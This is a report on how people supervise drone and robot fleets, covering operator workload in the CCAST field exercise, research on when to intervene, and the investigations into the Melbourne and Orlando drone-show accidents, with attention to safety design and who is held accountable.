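The robots were four types of drone and one type of ground rover, all small commercial models costing between about $750 and $3,900 each. They searched the town for printed tags that stood for hostile fighters, explosives, civilians and clues. Some tags came with a Bluetooth beacon that could disable a robot until a "medic" revived it.

CCAST was closer to a centrally coordinated fleet than to a robot swarm. The robots reported over a mobile-phone network to a central dispatcher, a program that passed on the operator's commands and could choose which robots carried them out. But each robot planned its own route and tried to resolve blockages by itself, and a drone with a low battery could hand its task to another. The exercise is therefore better evidence about supervising a large fleet of fairly autonomous machines than about predicting emergent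 behaviour.

*Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) describes a truly decentralised method that was included in an earlier OFFSET exercise. The user marks regions of interest on a tablet, and the robots divide the exploration among themselves. The researchers expected that the user would not have to manage each robot, but they had not yet measured the user's workload.

CCAST's operator, the "swarm commander", worked in a room with no view of the robots and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town. The team wrote a mission plan beforehand. The commander started the plan's phases one by one and then issued further commands, such as to survey a building or follow a target. The commander could assign a command to particular robots or to a group, or let the dispatcher choose. If drones blocked one another for too long, the commander could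 move them to a slightly different height, stop them or call them back.

Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and the noise in the room. Neural networks used these readings to estimate mental, physical, hearing and speaking load separately. Every five seconds, the software combined these estimates with a value for visual load into a workload score from 0 to 100. A score of 60 or more counted as overload.

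| Period | Number of estimates | Share in overload |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 measured shifts | 12,181 | 3.1% |
| 16 November, first 35 minutes | 432 | 16.2% |
| 16 November, rest of the shift | 1,216 | 4.7% |
| 17 November, midday shift | 1,250 | 6.1% |
| 18 November, afternoon shift with two commanders (one measured) | 1,046 | 0% |

Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with "Yes!" and call the workload manageable, while *GURU* stresses that it repeatedly crossed the overload threshold. Both descriptions fit the data, since overload was rare on average but occurred in eight of the 12 shifts. For oversight, the timing of overload matters more than the average. Group commands kept the workload down until the commander needed to know about individual robots. On 16 November, when visitors were watching, the commander launched dozens of robots within seconds by starting a plan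 with only eight commands. Seven minutes later, the workload score peaked at 70 while the commander was trying to work out which drones were still blocked and whether the returning ones had finished or were out of action. That shift's longest overload, which lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds, also came during a count of which robots were still active and which needed new batteries.

The 3.1 per cent figure is rough. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers used an average from a model for visual load, although they expected visual load to be a main part of this job. That could hide some overload, but stress also raised the commanders' heart and breathing rates, which made their physical load look too high. The networks had also learned from a simulation in which one person supervised a single aircraft.

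Both "one person" and "a hundred robots" also need qualifying. In the 35 minutes that the visitors observed on 16 November, the commander deployed 74 different real robots. The count reached 103 only after the team added simulated robots, and it covers every robot used during the shift, not the number moving at once. Other staff watched for danger in the field, ran the dispatcher and swapped drone batteries, which lasted 10 to 20 minutes. Both commanders had helped to develop the system over four years and used its interface every week. In The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*, Adams calls the work a first step towards the data that such deliveries would need, not a final solution.

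The number of working robots also changes as they fail, recharge and return, and Hunt and colleagues tested how this affects the person watching. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and viewers named its colour and rated their mental workload from 1 to 7. In the first study, the swarm had 4 to 20 drones and grew or shrank by two between clips. After a small decrease, viewers tended to report a workload as high as before or higher than they normally reported for a swarm of that size. After a small increase, they reported the same or less.

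In the second study, which used up to 24 drones, larger jumps in swarm size no longer had this effect on workload, but they did affect accuracy. Viewers identified the missing drone less often when the swarm had suddenly grown by eight than when its size had stayed the same. A mass launch is a similar jump, so an operator may miss the most when many robots start moving close together. But the clips tested only monitoring, and Hunt and colleagues point out that software could do much of that, leaving the operator to assign tasks and handle unfamiliar problems.

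### When intervening makes things worse

A swarm sometimes does better when its operator leaves it alone, although the fan-out formula treats neglect as harmful. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) introduced the term "neglect benevolence" for this effect. After a command, the robots need time to settle into the new pattern, and another command during that time can set them back. In the experiment, participants directed a swarm that searched for targets. The researchers found some evidence of the effect, and participants used it in two ways that worked equally well. Communication delays made the swarm harder to control, but a display that predicted its movements removed this difficulty.

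A made-up example shows why the timing of a command matters. Suppose robots are spreading out from a launch point to form a ring with a radius of 10 metres. Each robot slows down as it nears its place, moving each second at a tenth of the remaining distance per second. The operator then decides that the radius should be only 4 metres. If the new command goes out at the start, the robots take 37 seconds to come within 10 centimetres of the new radius. If the operator waits 5 seconds, the robots have already reached 3.93 metres, because they moved faster under the original command, and the new command only has to hold them there. If the operator waits 10 seconds, the robots have gone too far and the whole manoeuvre takes 41 seconds.

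The best moment to send a command is harder to find when robots also respond to one another. In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (2014), Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues proved that the effect exists for a class of systems with linear equations of motion, and gave an algorithm that calculates when to send the command. They thought people were poor at estimating this moment unaided. But in an experiment reported in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (2015), Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues found that people can learn to come close to the best timing, and that suitable displays help. Bad timing can do more harm than delay. In Verbruggen's example, a partly scattered swarm breaks up further because its operator keeps ordering it to regroup.

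A rule that operators must step in as soon as something looks wrong would therefore sometimes require them to make things worse. But a rule that simply allowed waiting would be hard to enforce, because an operator who is deliberately letting the swarm settle and one who has stopped paying attention both do nothing. A better rule would require operators to keep watching, know how long the swarm normally takes to settle, and act if it takes longer. Designers would have to measure that time and show it on the display. The system would also have to record what the operator could see, so investigators could judge a decision to wait by the information available at the time.

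These findings apply to commands that steer a swarm towards a goal. They do not justify delaying an emergency stop when a person is in danger, provided engineers have checked that it is safe for the whole swarm to stop.

### Why a human in the loop is not enough

Low workload and good timing help little if the operator's screen leaves out important information. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) examines this problem for drone swarms in disaster response. The report, a literature review with no new experiment, comes from STEADFAST, a Dutch research project that develops teams of people and drone swarms for soldiers and emergency services.

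Longo distinguishes three levels. The "interface" is where an operator works with the swarm. The "infrastructure" is the organisation around the operator, including its roles, training, procedures and records. The "imaginary" consists of laws, policies and shared assumptions about what a crisis is and what it justifies. Longo mainly argues that the hardest problems arise where these levels meet, so a remedy at one level alone will fail.

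The interface filters what the operator sees. Software first merges the sensor readings, scores them and ranks them. It may highlight body heat, for example, and smooth over areas where the readings are uncertain. Longo's main example is triage, deciding which casualties to help first. In a 2023 study that the report cites, drones estimated people's heart rates with an overall error of 14.3 beats per minute and failed in a third of the recordings. Movement, blood, dirt and skin tone all affected the result. If the screen shows only a category and one confidence score for each casualty, the operator cannot tell which of these problems applies.

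The organisation may then build its procedures around that screen. Its records show that the operator approved a category, but not how uncertain the category was. If a casualty dies, the records point to the operator, who becomes what Elish (2019) calls a moral crumple zone. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the organisation and the designers, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the passengers. The public may also come to assume that anyone the drones did not find did not need rescuing.

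Requiring a human in the loop to approve or supervise the system's actions does not solve this. Longo adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and fitting intentions. A supervisor who lacks the first two can only rubber-stamp the system's decisions. Longo does not ask for a person to direct every drone. Software can handle navigation and searching, while people and institutions control the mission's purpose and limits, how the system classifies people, and the review afterwards. The report also cites triage experiments from 2025 in which people stayed more engaged when the system gave advice or took on delegated tasks than when it did the triage itself.

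OFFSET provides a field example of the first two conditions. At 13:31 on 17 November, the CCAST team's commander launched a mission in stronger gusts than the team had flown in before. The headset was not receiving the robots' positions. Drones of an older model began falling from the sky almost at once, and colleagues urged the commander to recall the rest of that model. The commander could not start recalling them until 13:37, after the data had returned. For about six minutes, a human was in the loop without the information or the power to intervene. If a drone had hit one of the safety staff, the records would have shown who launched the mission, but the wind, the old drones, the faulty connection and the team's decision to fly would have been just as relevant.

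The workload score is a poor warning of such a loss of control. The longest overload in the exercise had come about 45 minutes earlier, while the commander was struggling with system faults and the team was switching to simulated vehicles. The other commander recalled that the team kept issuing commands during a period when the positions on the display were at least half a minute old. "We were flying blind," the commander said. A drone flying at 5 metres per second covers 150 metres in half a minute.

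Longo recommends that displays show uncertainty and conflicting readings, but Adams and colleagues expect that showing the system's confidence in each detection could increase the commander's workload. OFFSET largely avoided this problem because its robots only had to recognise printed tags. A swarm searching rubble for injured people would produce far more uncertain detections, so the OFFSET figures probably understate the workload of a disaster operator who is shown that uncertainty.

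One response is to let the software take over tasks when the operator is overloaded. Adams's group had already done this in a laboratory, using its workload estimates. Longo warns that operators may not understand why the system is taking over, and that employers may reuse the data to judge their staff. In the OFFSET data, stress raised the workload scores, so such a system might take tasks away from a commander who was nervous but coping.

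Another response is to add people. On the afternoon of 18 November, two commanders split the town between them. The researchers measured the workload of one, who was never overloaded. The other felt busier than usual, partly because it was hard to tell near the boundary whose command had caused what. The system's log did not record which commander had issued each command, so after a collision no one could have used it to determine whose command was the cause.

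## The loss of 427 drones at a Melbourne light show

On the evening of 14 July 2023, 500 drones took off from a wharf in Melbourne's Docklands. Each flew through its own preset list of timed waypoints, as little as 1.5 metres from its neighbours. None had sensors for avoiding collisions, so only accurate positions and timing kept them apart. They were a centrally coordinated fleet, not a decentralised swarm, although the official report uses the word "swarm" throughout.

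The accident still matters for swarms because a single cause disabled hundreds of robots in under three minutes while one pilot tried to work out what was wrong. It is also unusually well documented. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), the government body that investigates transport accidents, had a recording of the pilot's screen and voice. The final report, which the ATSB published in July 2025 as *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2*, covers parts of the evening second by second.

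The drones were quadcopters made by the Chinese company Damoda, each 36 centimetres square and weighing 725 grams. A company called Australian Traffic Network operated them. The ten-minute show was to precede a football match between the Australian and French women's teams. The pilot in command ran the control station, a laptop linked to all the drones by Wi-Fi, while a copilot watched the sky.

### From launch to loss of contact

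| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:30:15 | The pilot gives the launch command, which starts a ten-second countdown |
| About 18:30:40 | Fifteen seconds after take-off, 45 drones show errors |
| 18:31:05 | The pilot warns people nearby that drones may fall on them |
| 18:31:11 | The drones begin to move out over the harbour, as programmed |
| 18:31:36 | The copilot calls for a pause |
| About 18:31:41 | More than half of the drones show errors |
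| 18:31:43 | The pilot orders the drones to hold position, but has not selected any drones, so the command fails |
| 18:31:48 | A new hold command reaches every connected drone; the first autopilot failure appears |
| 18:32:24 | The pilot tells the copilot to cut the motors of a drone that has flown off |
| 18:32:30 to 18:32:50 | The control station loses contact with almost 400 drones |
| About 18:40 | The last working drone returns to the wharf |

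Divers recovered 236 of the 427 drones that ended up in the water. Nobody was hurt, unlike at an Orlando show the following year.

The drones were still hovering above the wharf in ten layers of 50 when, at 18:30:42, the copilot called out that more than 50 were out of position. The fleet moved out over the water 29 seconds later, while the crew were still interpreting the errors, because nothing in the launch sequence required the pilot to confirm that the drones were fit to continue.

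The hold command that took effect came 93 seconds after the launch command. The failed attempt had delayed it by five seconds, which probably made little difference because holding position did not save the drones.

### Why the drones could not hold position

Damoda's wind limit for these drones was 8 metres per second. The control station estimated the wind speed from the drones' movements, and the estimate reached the limit at about the time of take-off. Ten seconds later it was 9.9 metres per second. As the drones moved into the show area, the estimate rose from 8.3 to 18.5 metres per second within 40 seconds.

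A quadcopter holds its position in wind by leaning into it, so that part of its thrust pushes against the wind. At an angle *θ* from the horizontal, only *T* cos *θ* of its thrust *T* supports its weight. The flight logs contained angles of up to 53 degrees, with the motors at full throttle. The cosine of 53 degrees is about 0.6, so a drone leaning that far stays up only if its thrust is at least 1.7 times its weight. Damoda concluded that the motors could no longer provide enough lift, and that the drones moved up and down and slowly sank.

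Hovering was therefore no safe state in Melbourne. The pilot's command told the drones to do exactly what the wind had made impossible.

The ATSB's explanations of the losses are not entirely consistent. In its summary, it attributes most of them to failsafe modes (automatic emergency responses). But according to the screen recording, most drones were still in hold mode when contact broke off. In its detailed analysis, the ATSB accepts Damoda's explanation that they sank for lack of lift, which fits the data better.

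### Emergency responses that work for one drone

Each of the available emergency responses makes sense for a single drone in trouble. Their effects are different when hundreds of drones are in trouble at once:

| Response | What one drone does | Effect with a large group over water |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Keeps its position and height | In too strong a wind, the whole group sinks |
| Return to launch | Flies back to the launch site | Drones converge without being able to avoid one another |
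| Land | Comes down directly below | The drones are lost, because they do not float |
| Geofence response | Turns back after crossing the boundary of the flying area, and stops its motors if it stays outside | Drones fly back through the group or fall out of control |

The operator and manufacturer knew about part of this problem. Pilots were supposed to use the return command only for single drones or small groups, because returning the whole fleet would probably have caused many collisions. Pilots therefore had no good command for a fault that affected the whole fleet. Ordering the drones to land once they were over the harbour would still have put them in the water.

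The drones' responses also interfered with one another, because no drone could take account of what its neighbours were doing. When contact broke off, many drones were trying to hold position, some were returning and others, mostly those with autopilot failures, were landing. Seven were continuing the show. At least 11 had crossed the geofence. Harbour cameras filmed drones from the upper layers dropping into the layers below and hitting other drones.

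The error threshold had a similar weakness. It measured how far a drone had strayed from its planned position, which is a poor guide to how close it is to hitting another drone. A drone reported a position error once it was more than 0.8 metres from its target, but two drones 1.5 metres apart can drift into each other before either has strayed that far.

The procedure for an autopilot failure also relied on faults occurring one at a time. The pilot was to send the drone back, fly it by hand if that failed, and put it down in the water as a last resort. The pilot had never seen more than one such failure at a time, and now had up to ten. Even at ten seconds per drone, handling ten would have taken 100 seconds, but the mass loss of contact began 42 seconds after the first failure. When the copilot then asked whether the drones could be landed, the pilot replied that they were offline and could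 not be selected.

A true swarm, in which each drone senses its neighbours, might have avoided some of the collisions. The drones would still have sunk if their motors were too weak for the wind, and moving aside for one another would have used some of the thrust they needed to stay up.

### Alerts on the control station

The pilot could have seen the wind speed on the screen. In April 2023, Damoda had supplied the operator with a new version of its control software, which showed the highest wind speed encountered by any connected drone. The reading was in the upper right corner throughout the flight, but neither the pilot nor the copilot knew it was there. The pilot learned of it from a colleague after the accident, and told investigators that they would probably have stopped the show when the wind reached the limit if they had noticed the reading.

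The software gave no alarm when the wind passed the limit. Damoda thought pilots should watch the wind speed reading. The ATSB replied that crewed aircraft commonly have a stall warning as well as an airspeed indicator, because a busy pilot may overlook the number.

The software did display errors prominently. Each affected drone had its own box on the screen, coloured by how urgently it needed help. Red meant that the pilot had to act at once, orange that the drone was returning automatically, and blue that the pilot only had to keep an eye on it. Being out of position was a blue error, which is reasonable if a gust has nudged one drone. At the worst moment, however, 397 of the 500 drones reported it. The software put them all in the least urgent category, and there were too many boxes to fit on the screen.

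The important information was that something was pushing the whole fleet out of position. The control station could show pop-up warnings about groups of drones, but the examples in the report concern failed uploads and commands. A simple alarm that counted drones out of position, set to go off at a tenth of the fleet, would have sounded about 17 seconds after take-off, when the drones were still above the wharf. The pilot would not have learned the cause from it, but it would also have worked for causes other than wind.

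Such a count is harder to design for a decentralised swarm, whose robots have no planned positions to stray from. Its control station would need another measure of normal behaviour, such as the usual spacing between robots or the time the group takes to settle after a command.

The ATSB did not find that the missing wind alarm contributed to the accident. It reasoned that the crew did not know about the wind display, so an alarm would have had to draw their attention to both the display and the excessive wind, and nobody can determine whether a function that did not exist would have done so. This is a strict standard. A pop-up giving the wind speed and the limit would have required no knowledge of the display. The pilot might not have acted on it in time, though they would have had about half a minute before the drones left the wharf.

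### Why the pilot launched

The crew had plenty of warning about the wind before take-off. The forecast for Essendon Airport, 11 kilometres away, was for severe turbulence and winds of 18 knots (about 9 metres per second), with gusts of 28 knots (about 14 metres per second). The crew expected the wind to ease by the time of the show. Using a handheld meter on the wharf, they mostly measured 5.5 to 7 metres per second, with gusts above the limit.

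The operator's checklist called for a wind reading every five minutes during the last half-hour before launch, "if the pilot has capacity". The last reading, 13 minutes before launch, was 7 metres per second. The pilot pointed out that they had not measured the wind at the height of the show. The copilot replied that they only had to get the show off the ground and over the dock.

Sending a single drone up to that height would very probably have answered the question. Five weeks earlier, the operator had added this option, which it called a weather drone, to its wind management plan. But the wind plan was an appendix to the event plan, and the checklists the crew used did not mention it. Both pilots said they were unaware that the wind plan was attached.

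The pilot also had too much else to do. The pilot had never moved a whole show before, but had to move this one because the 15-metre mast of a moored boat stood in the drones' path. Waiting for a colleague to call back and then making the change together took 18 of the last 30 minutes. The ATSB estimated that someone familiar with the task would have needed about five. The copilot had flown only one show in the previous six months, so the pilot took over some of the copilot's work with the client and the support crew. The pilot was also doing the job of the company's operations manager, who had recently left and not been replaced.

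Adams and colleagues measured their commanders' workload while the robots were operating, but in Melbourne much of what went wrong happened before any drone took off. Limiting how many robots one person may supervise would not address this, because the pilot was busy with a boat mast, a phone call and a client.

The crew was also under pressure to go ahead. The harbour authority had closed the water for 15 minutes from 18:30 and had refused to move the slot to a calmer time. The client had spent a lot of money, and the company's new chief executive and chief operating officer had travelled to Melbourne to watch. The operator had never cancelled a show because of wind. The pilot was formally in charge that evening, but the copilot, who kept telling the pilot that conditions were good enough, was the company's chief remote pilot and therefore more senior.

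The last item on the checklist was a question about the pilot's confidence, and the pilot answered "terrified". The copilot remarked that the wind had died down, and the pilot launched. The investigators list this exchange in an appendix but do not discuss it in their analysis. Whatever the pilot meant, no answer would have stopped the launch automatically, so the decision stayed with the pilot, who was under pressure.

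### What the regulator had approved

Australian rules forbid anyone to fly more than one drone at a time without specific approval from the Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA). In May 2023, CASA gave the operator and certain named pilots a 12-month approval for flying several drones at once, including at night. Among its conditions, the operator had to:

- publish a notice to other airspace users about each operation;
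- follow its own operations manual;
- use only Damoda drones weighing up to 750 grams;
- use drones with a suitable failsafe for a lost data link;
- keep the public at the distances given in its own operations library, a companion set of documents to the manual.

The operator could plan a show anywhere in Australia if it met the conditions, and it assessed each site itself. CASA had approved a way of working and the pilots who would use it, so it did not have to approve the Docklands show individually. Because the approval referred to the operator's own documents, breaking a company limit could also mean breaking the terms of the approval. The weakness of this arrangement is that it depends on what the company puts in those documents, which did not include the weather drone.

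None of the approval conditions that the ATSB lists covers many drones failing together. The condition on lost data links applies to each drone separately. The operator's manual required a second pilot, but the approval did not. Neither required the two pilots to train in working together, as pilots must for crewed aircraft with more than one pilot.

The crew broke two limits. The operations library allowed night shows up to 120 metres without further permission, but after moving the show to clear the mast, the pilot had programmed a maximum height of 126 metres. The pilot noticed this before launch, but the colleague on the phone thought it acceptable because some surrounding buildings were taller.

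The other limit was the exclusion zone, the area around the flying space that the operator had to keep clear of the public. At the maximum permitted height, it had to be at least 70 metres wide. The pilot left 47 to 54 metres to a jetty that anyone could walk onto, and had told the copilot before the show that this was too short.

According to the ATSB, neither breach contributed to the accident, but both increased the risk to bystanders. The wind would have brought the drones down at 120 metres too. Nobody was hurt, but that does not show that the smaller zone was adequate.

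Even the full 70 metres might not have been enough, because the operator's calculation assumed wind within the drones' limit. The investigators found that wind at twice the limit required a zone more than 100 metres wide. Ignoring air resistance, an object takes about five seconds to fall 126 metres, so an extra 8 metres per second of wind could carry it up to 40 metres further. The exclusion zone was meant to protect people if the drones failed, but in Melbourne the wind that made them fail also widened the area in which they could come down. The two safeguards, flyable drones and a clear area beneath them, were therefore not independent.

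### What the recordings established

The pilot had started the screen recording 50 minutes before launch because the company's checklist required it. It captured the pilot's commands, the errors, the wind reading and the conversation around the laptop. The investigators also had footage from six harbour cameras, weather observations and the flight logs of the drones that had not ended up in the water.

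The investigators used this material to test several explanations. The drones' positions on the screen matched the film, which they would not have done if someone had fed the drones false satellite positions. If someone had taken control of the fleet, the recording should have contained commands or mode changes that did not come from the pilot or the drones' own programs, but it contained none. The investigators also copied the wind readings from the recording at five-second intervals and found that the wind was over the limit before the drones left the wharf. Nothing in the conversation suggested that the crew had noticed.

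The investigators could not determine how high the drones flew or whether any left the exclusion zone, because the recording contained only what was visible on the screen, and a status window had covered the map during the move over the harbour. They also could not count every type of error. At most 73 drones had stayed dry, so the flight logs came mainly from those drones. Damoda, which had an interest in the result, analysed the logs. However, the film and the airport's observations also point to strong wind, so that finding does not depend on Damoda alone.

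Investigators would learn much less about a decentralised swarm from a screen recording. In Melbourne, the investigators knew where each drone should have been at any moment and could measure how far it had strayed. With a decentralised swarm, they would depend on the robots' internal logs, and most of the robots would be under water after an accident like this one.

### How the findings divide between pilot, operator and manufacturer

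The ATSB separates factors that contributed to an accident from those that only increased the risk. It also states that its findings do not assign blame or liability. Sorted by who was in a position to act, they look like this:

| Finding | Who could have acted | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Launch near the wind limit, with worse conditions likely higher up | Pilot | Contributed |
| No weather drone | Pilot and copilot | Contributed |
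| Crew unaware of the wind reading | Pilot and copilot | Contributed |
| High workload before launch | Mainly the operator | Contributed |
| Pressure to go ahead | Operator, client and harbour authority | Contributed |
| Wind above the limit, then more than double the limit (two findings) | Nobody | Contributed |
| Show too high and exclusion zone too small | Pilot | Increased risk |
| No formal training on the new software | Operator | Increased risk |
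| Weather drone missing from the procedures | Operator | Increased risk |
| No active wind alarm | Manufacturer | Increased risk |

The contributing factors mostly concern the crew, while all the failings attributed to the operator or manufacturer are listed as factors that increased the risk. Yet the distinction between the categories is small. The investigators found that the crew's ignorance of the wind reading contributed to the accident, but that the lack of training that would have told them about it only increased the risk. They also thought that a timely check of the pilots' knowledge would have made the pilots more likely to notice the wind.

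The classification follows from the evidence, because a recording can prove that a pilot did not react to a number on a screen, but not what the pilot would have done after a training course. Investigators who demand strong evidence of causation will therefore tend to attribute more causes to the pilot and fewer to management or the software company. This is one way an operator can end up in a moral crumple zone without anyone intending it. *Vivid Sydney drone show on ice after 89 plunge into Darling Harbour* (Nelson, 2026) gives the findings in a single sentence, which mentions the wind and the pilot's unawareness of the reading but not the training or the missing alarm.

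The full report is fairer than that. It attributes the pilot's decision to the staffing, the time limit and other people's expectations, and it addresses its recommendations to the two companies. It makes none to CASA, although it notes that the approval required no training in teamwork.

### What changed afterwards

The operator now has two CASA-approved pilots at every show and limits interruptions before launch. It has also added points in the launch sequence where the crew decide whether to continue, so the drones no longer move out over the water by default. Its procedures now include a wind check at show height, and the ATSB's *No trigger in key operational documents to use weather drone* records that issue as adequately addressed.

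Pilot training has been harder to settle. The operator's pilots studied the software in more detail and documented every feature they could identify. The ATSB welcomed this but objected that the document covered only the current version of the software (ATSB, 2025). It recommended a process to ensure that all pilots understand future changes before they fly with them, and the issue was still open in May 2026.

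Damoda took longer to respond, and was only considering a wind alarm when the final report came out. It released one on 20 April 2026, nine months after the recommendation and more than two and a half years after the accident. The alarm displays pop-ups at three increasing wind speeds, and the pilot must acknowledge each one. The ATSB closed the issue three days later (ATSB, 2025).

The design is still worth testing under realistic conditions. In the earlier software, a pop-up about several drones blocked every other action until the pilot acknowledged it. If the new pop-ups do the same, a pilot whose wind reading climbs by 10 metres per second in 40 seconds, as it did in Melbourne, may have to dismiss three messages while trying to stop the fleet.

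A wind alarm also doesn't protect against other causes of failure. On 25 May 2026, 89 of about 1,000 drones came down during a show at the Vivid Sydney festival. Cove (2026), in *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash sends drones falling*, reports that 83 fell into the harbour and six onto land or structures, including a bridge. The operator, SkyMagic, said that an unexpected change in radio frequency left the drones unable to determine their positions accurately enough, so they started their failsafe landings. If so, dozens of drones again ended up in the water because each one did what its designers intended.

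*A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (2026), a commentary on the Sydney accident by Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts, argues that industry and regulators concentrate on preventing failures and pay far less attention to what an aircraft does after one. Mejias and Roberts want autonomous aircraft to look for safe landing places, choose the least risky and fly there. A large group would also have to divide the landing places among its members, because two hundred drones that each pick the safest nearby spot may all pick the same one.

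SkyMagic said that none of the Sydney drones had left the safety boundary, but a witness quoted by Nelson said that one had landed within metres of people he was with. The ATSB is investigating and plans to examine video and telemetry, the data that the drones transmitted in flight. If the telemetry includes positions, it may show whether any drone crossed the boundary, which the Melbourne recordings could not.

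## The child injured at an Orlando drone show

The Melbourne drones came down in water that the harbour authority had closed to boats. Seventeen months later, on 21 December 2024, dozens of drones fell during a holiday light show at Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, in front of thousands of people. One of them hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest. He needed open-heart surgery, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026).

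The operator was Sky Elements, a Texas company. Its Uvify IFO drones were 27 centimetres square and weighed just under a kilogram. Each followed a flight path computed in advance, so this was again a centrally coordinated fleet rather than a decentralised swarm. Wind had brought down the Melbourne drones, but in Orlando the sky was clear and the wind at a nearby airport was only about 3 metres per second. The problem came from a few wrong numbers that the crew had entered before take-off. These numbers applied to the whole fleet, and the drones could not detect the error.

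The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, issued preliminary findings in January 2025. Its conclusions, issued in September 2026, include a probable cause and differ from the preliminary findings in one important respect.

### From setup to collision

The crew laid out 500 drones in a grid on a small peninsula in the north-east corner of the lake. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, about five drones did not accept the launch data at first. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi, and all 500 were on the network about five minutes before showtime. After a restart of the whole fleet, all but two drones showed a green status. The crew removed those two, and the pilot started the countdown.

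The drones did not rise in even layers as planned. As they lit up and moved towards their places in the first picture, they changed position and height and collided. Video shows many falling and one streaking towards the audience. About 48 drones were lost or damaged, roughly a tenth of the fleet. Five of these probably sank in the lake.

The preliminary report attributes the uneven launch to two errors. The crew had not sent the launch parameter file, which contained the final flight paths, and the centre of the show was out of line. WDBO's *NTSB* (2026) reports that the September 2026 findings identified the second error as the probable cause: the pilot had failed to position the show's centre over the place where the drones stood. The centre was about 5 metres off, so the software assigned drones to the wrong flight paths, and several crossed on the way up.

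WDBO reports that only 498 of the 500 drones received the update when the crew adjusted the centre, and it does not mention an unsent file. The two drones that missed the update may be the two that the crew removed, in which case missing it did no harm. Otherwise, two drones flew a slightly different plan from the rest.

A simplified example shows how a shift of 5 metres can make drones collide. Ten drones stand in a row, one metre apart, and ten flight paths should begin directly above them, but someone places the show 5 metres too far to the right. Only the five drones on the right are now below the start of a path. If the software assigns each of these the path above it, the five on the left have to fly past them to reach the remaining starting points. The drones can then collide even though each one follows its instructions, because the fault is in the overall plan.

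The green status lights therefore gave little assurance, because they showed the status of individual drones and the error lay in how the drones' positions matched the show. The software could have checked for this error, since each drone has to track its own position to fly. Averaging the positions of the drones on the ground gives the true centre of the grid, and a program could refuse to launch if that point were more than, say, a metre from the centre the pilot had entered.

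### The boundary moved with the show

The show's heading was also wrong by about 7 degrees, which together with the misplaced centre moved the flying area about 18 metres closer to the spectators. A 7-degree rotation alone moves a point by about 12% of its distance from the pivot. That is 1.2 metres for a point 10 metres away, and 18 metres for a point almost 150 metres away, so the error was probably worst at the far edges of the show.

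A geofence should have limited the consequences. A stray drone that reaches the geofence's outer boundary, the "hard" fence, switches off its motors and falls, ideally into an area that the crew has kept clear. In Orlando, the crew had in effect anchored the fence to the show, so the mistaken rotation brought both the drones and the hard fence too close to the audience. A single cause had also undermined both safeguards in Melbourne.

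The fence's buffer was also set incorrectly. Twelve days before the show, Sky Elements had reduced its standard buffer from 5 metres to 1, but the pilot's laptop still had the old value. The wider buffer presumably let a stray drone travel 4 metres further towards the spectators before its motors stopped. If the errors simply add up on that side of the lake, the crowd lost about 22 metres of protection.

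A wrong value for a shared setting, such as the boundary of the working area, would affect every member of a decentralised swarm, even though the swarm would have no show centre to misplace.

Even a correctly placed geofence does not guarantee that drones fall where the crew expects. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) describes a show with 540 drones in which one Uvify IFO climbed out of formation to 196 metres. Vibration, possibly from a worn motor, had corrupted its height estimate, so its software calculated that it was sinking and added thrust. Outside the geofence, its motors cut out as designed, and it landed in a hedge 50 metres beyond the 60-metre-wide cleared area.

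### Why the pilot let the show continue

About 450 drones were still in the air after the collisions. The pilot watched them directly and through the data they sent back, and decided to let the show finish. He told investigators that this was the safest course for the audience and the aircraft, given the steps for pausing the show, the recovery of drones already in the air and their planned flight paths. The remaining drones finished the show and landed without further trouble.

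There is a good argument for that decision. Planners check the drones' paths against one another for the full length of a light show. A drone that stops and flies home leaves its checked path, and hundreds doing so together can collide. That is why the Melbourne operator told its pilots not to recall a whole fleet. Drones also use up their batteries if they hover while the pilot brings them down in groups.

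But the argument depends on the remaining paths being safe, and the pilot could hardly have known that. He continued the show without having established what had gone wrong. The drones were also flying closer to the crowd than he had planned, inside a fence that was in the wrong place. The absence of further problems is weak evidence that he chose correctly, since the same decision would have looked reckless if a second group of paths had crossed later in the show.

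A pause after the collisions would have come too late for the boy. It would have been more useful between lift-off and the first picture, when the layers of drones were visibly uneven. The Melbourne operator has since added a decision point at that stage. Software could help by comparing the drones' heights and positions with the plan, so that the pilot does not have to notice the problem and interpret it in a few seconds.

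The pilot could see the fleet but had no way to stop it that he trusted. Oversight requires an intervention that is safer than doing nothing. If pausing is more dangerous than carrying on, the operator has no safe state to put the group in, and somebody should find that out in a test over an empty field before the group flies for an audience.

### Who answers for the flight

The NTSB's probable cause, as WDBO reports it, names only the pilot. The other findings also concern the company, Sky Elements. It had no formal process for independently checking the critical settings before launch, so nobody caught the wrong centre, the wrong heading, the inconsistent update or the outdated fence, all of which a second person with a checklist could have found. Naming only the pilot risks making him a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a company that let one person's entries go unchecked.

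The boy's mother sued in August 2025, before the NTSB had reached its conclusions. According to News 6's *Mother of boy injured in downtown Orlando holiday drone show sues city*, she filed in the Circuit Court of the Ninth Judicial Circuit in Orange County, accusing five defendants of negligence:

| Defendant | Part in the show | Position in the suit |
|---|---|---|
| City of Orlando | Hired Sky Elements and hosted the show | Should have known that the equipment was high-risk and could endanger the public |
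| Sky Elements | Operated the fleet | Had to make sure that the drones were safe and that its crew could manage the fleet, and could have prevented flyaways |
| Uvify, Inc. and Uvify Co. Ltd. | Made the drones | Failed to design them so that one would not suddenly crash into the boy |
| SPH Engineering | Developed the drones' software | Accused of negligence, like the others |

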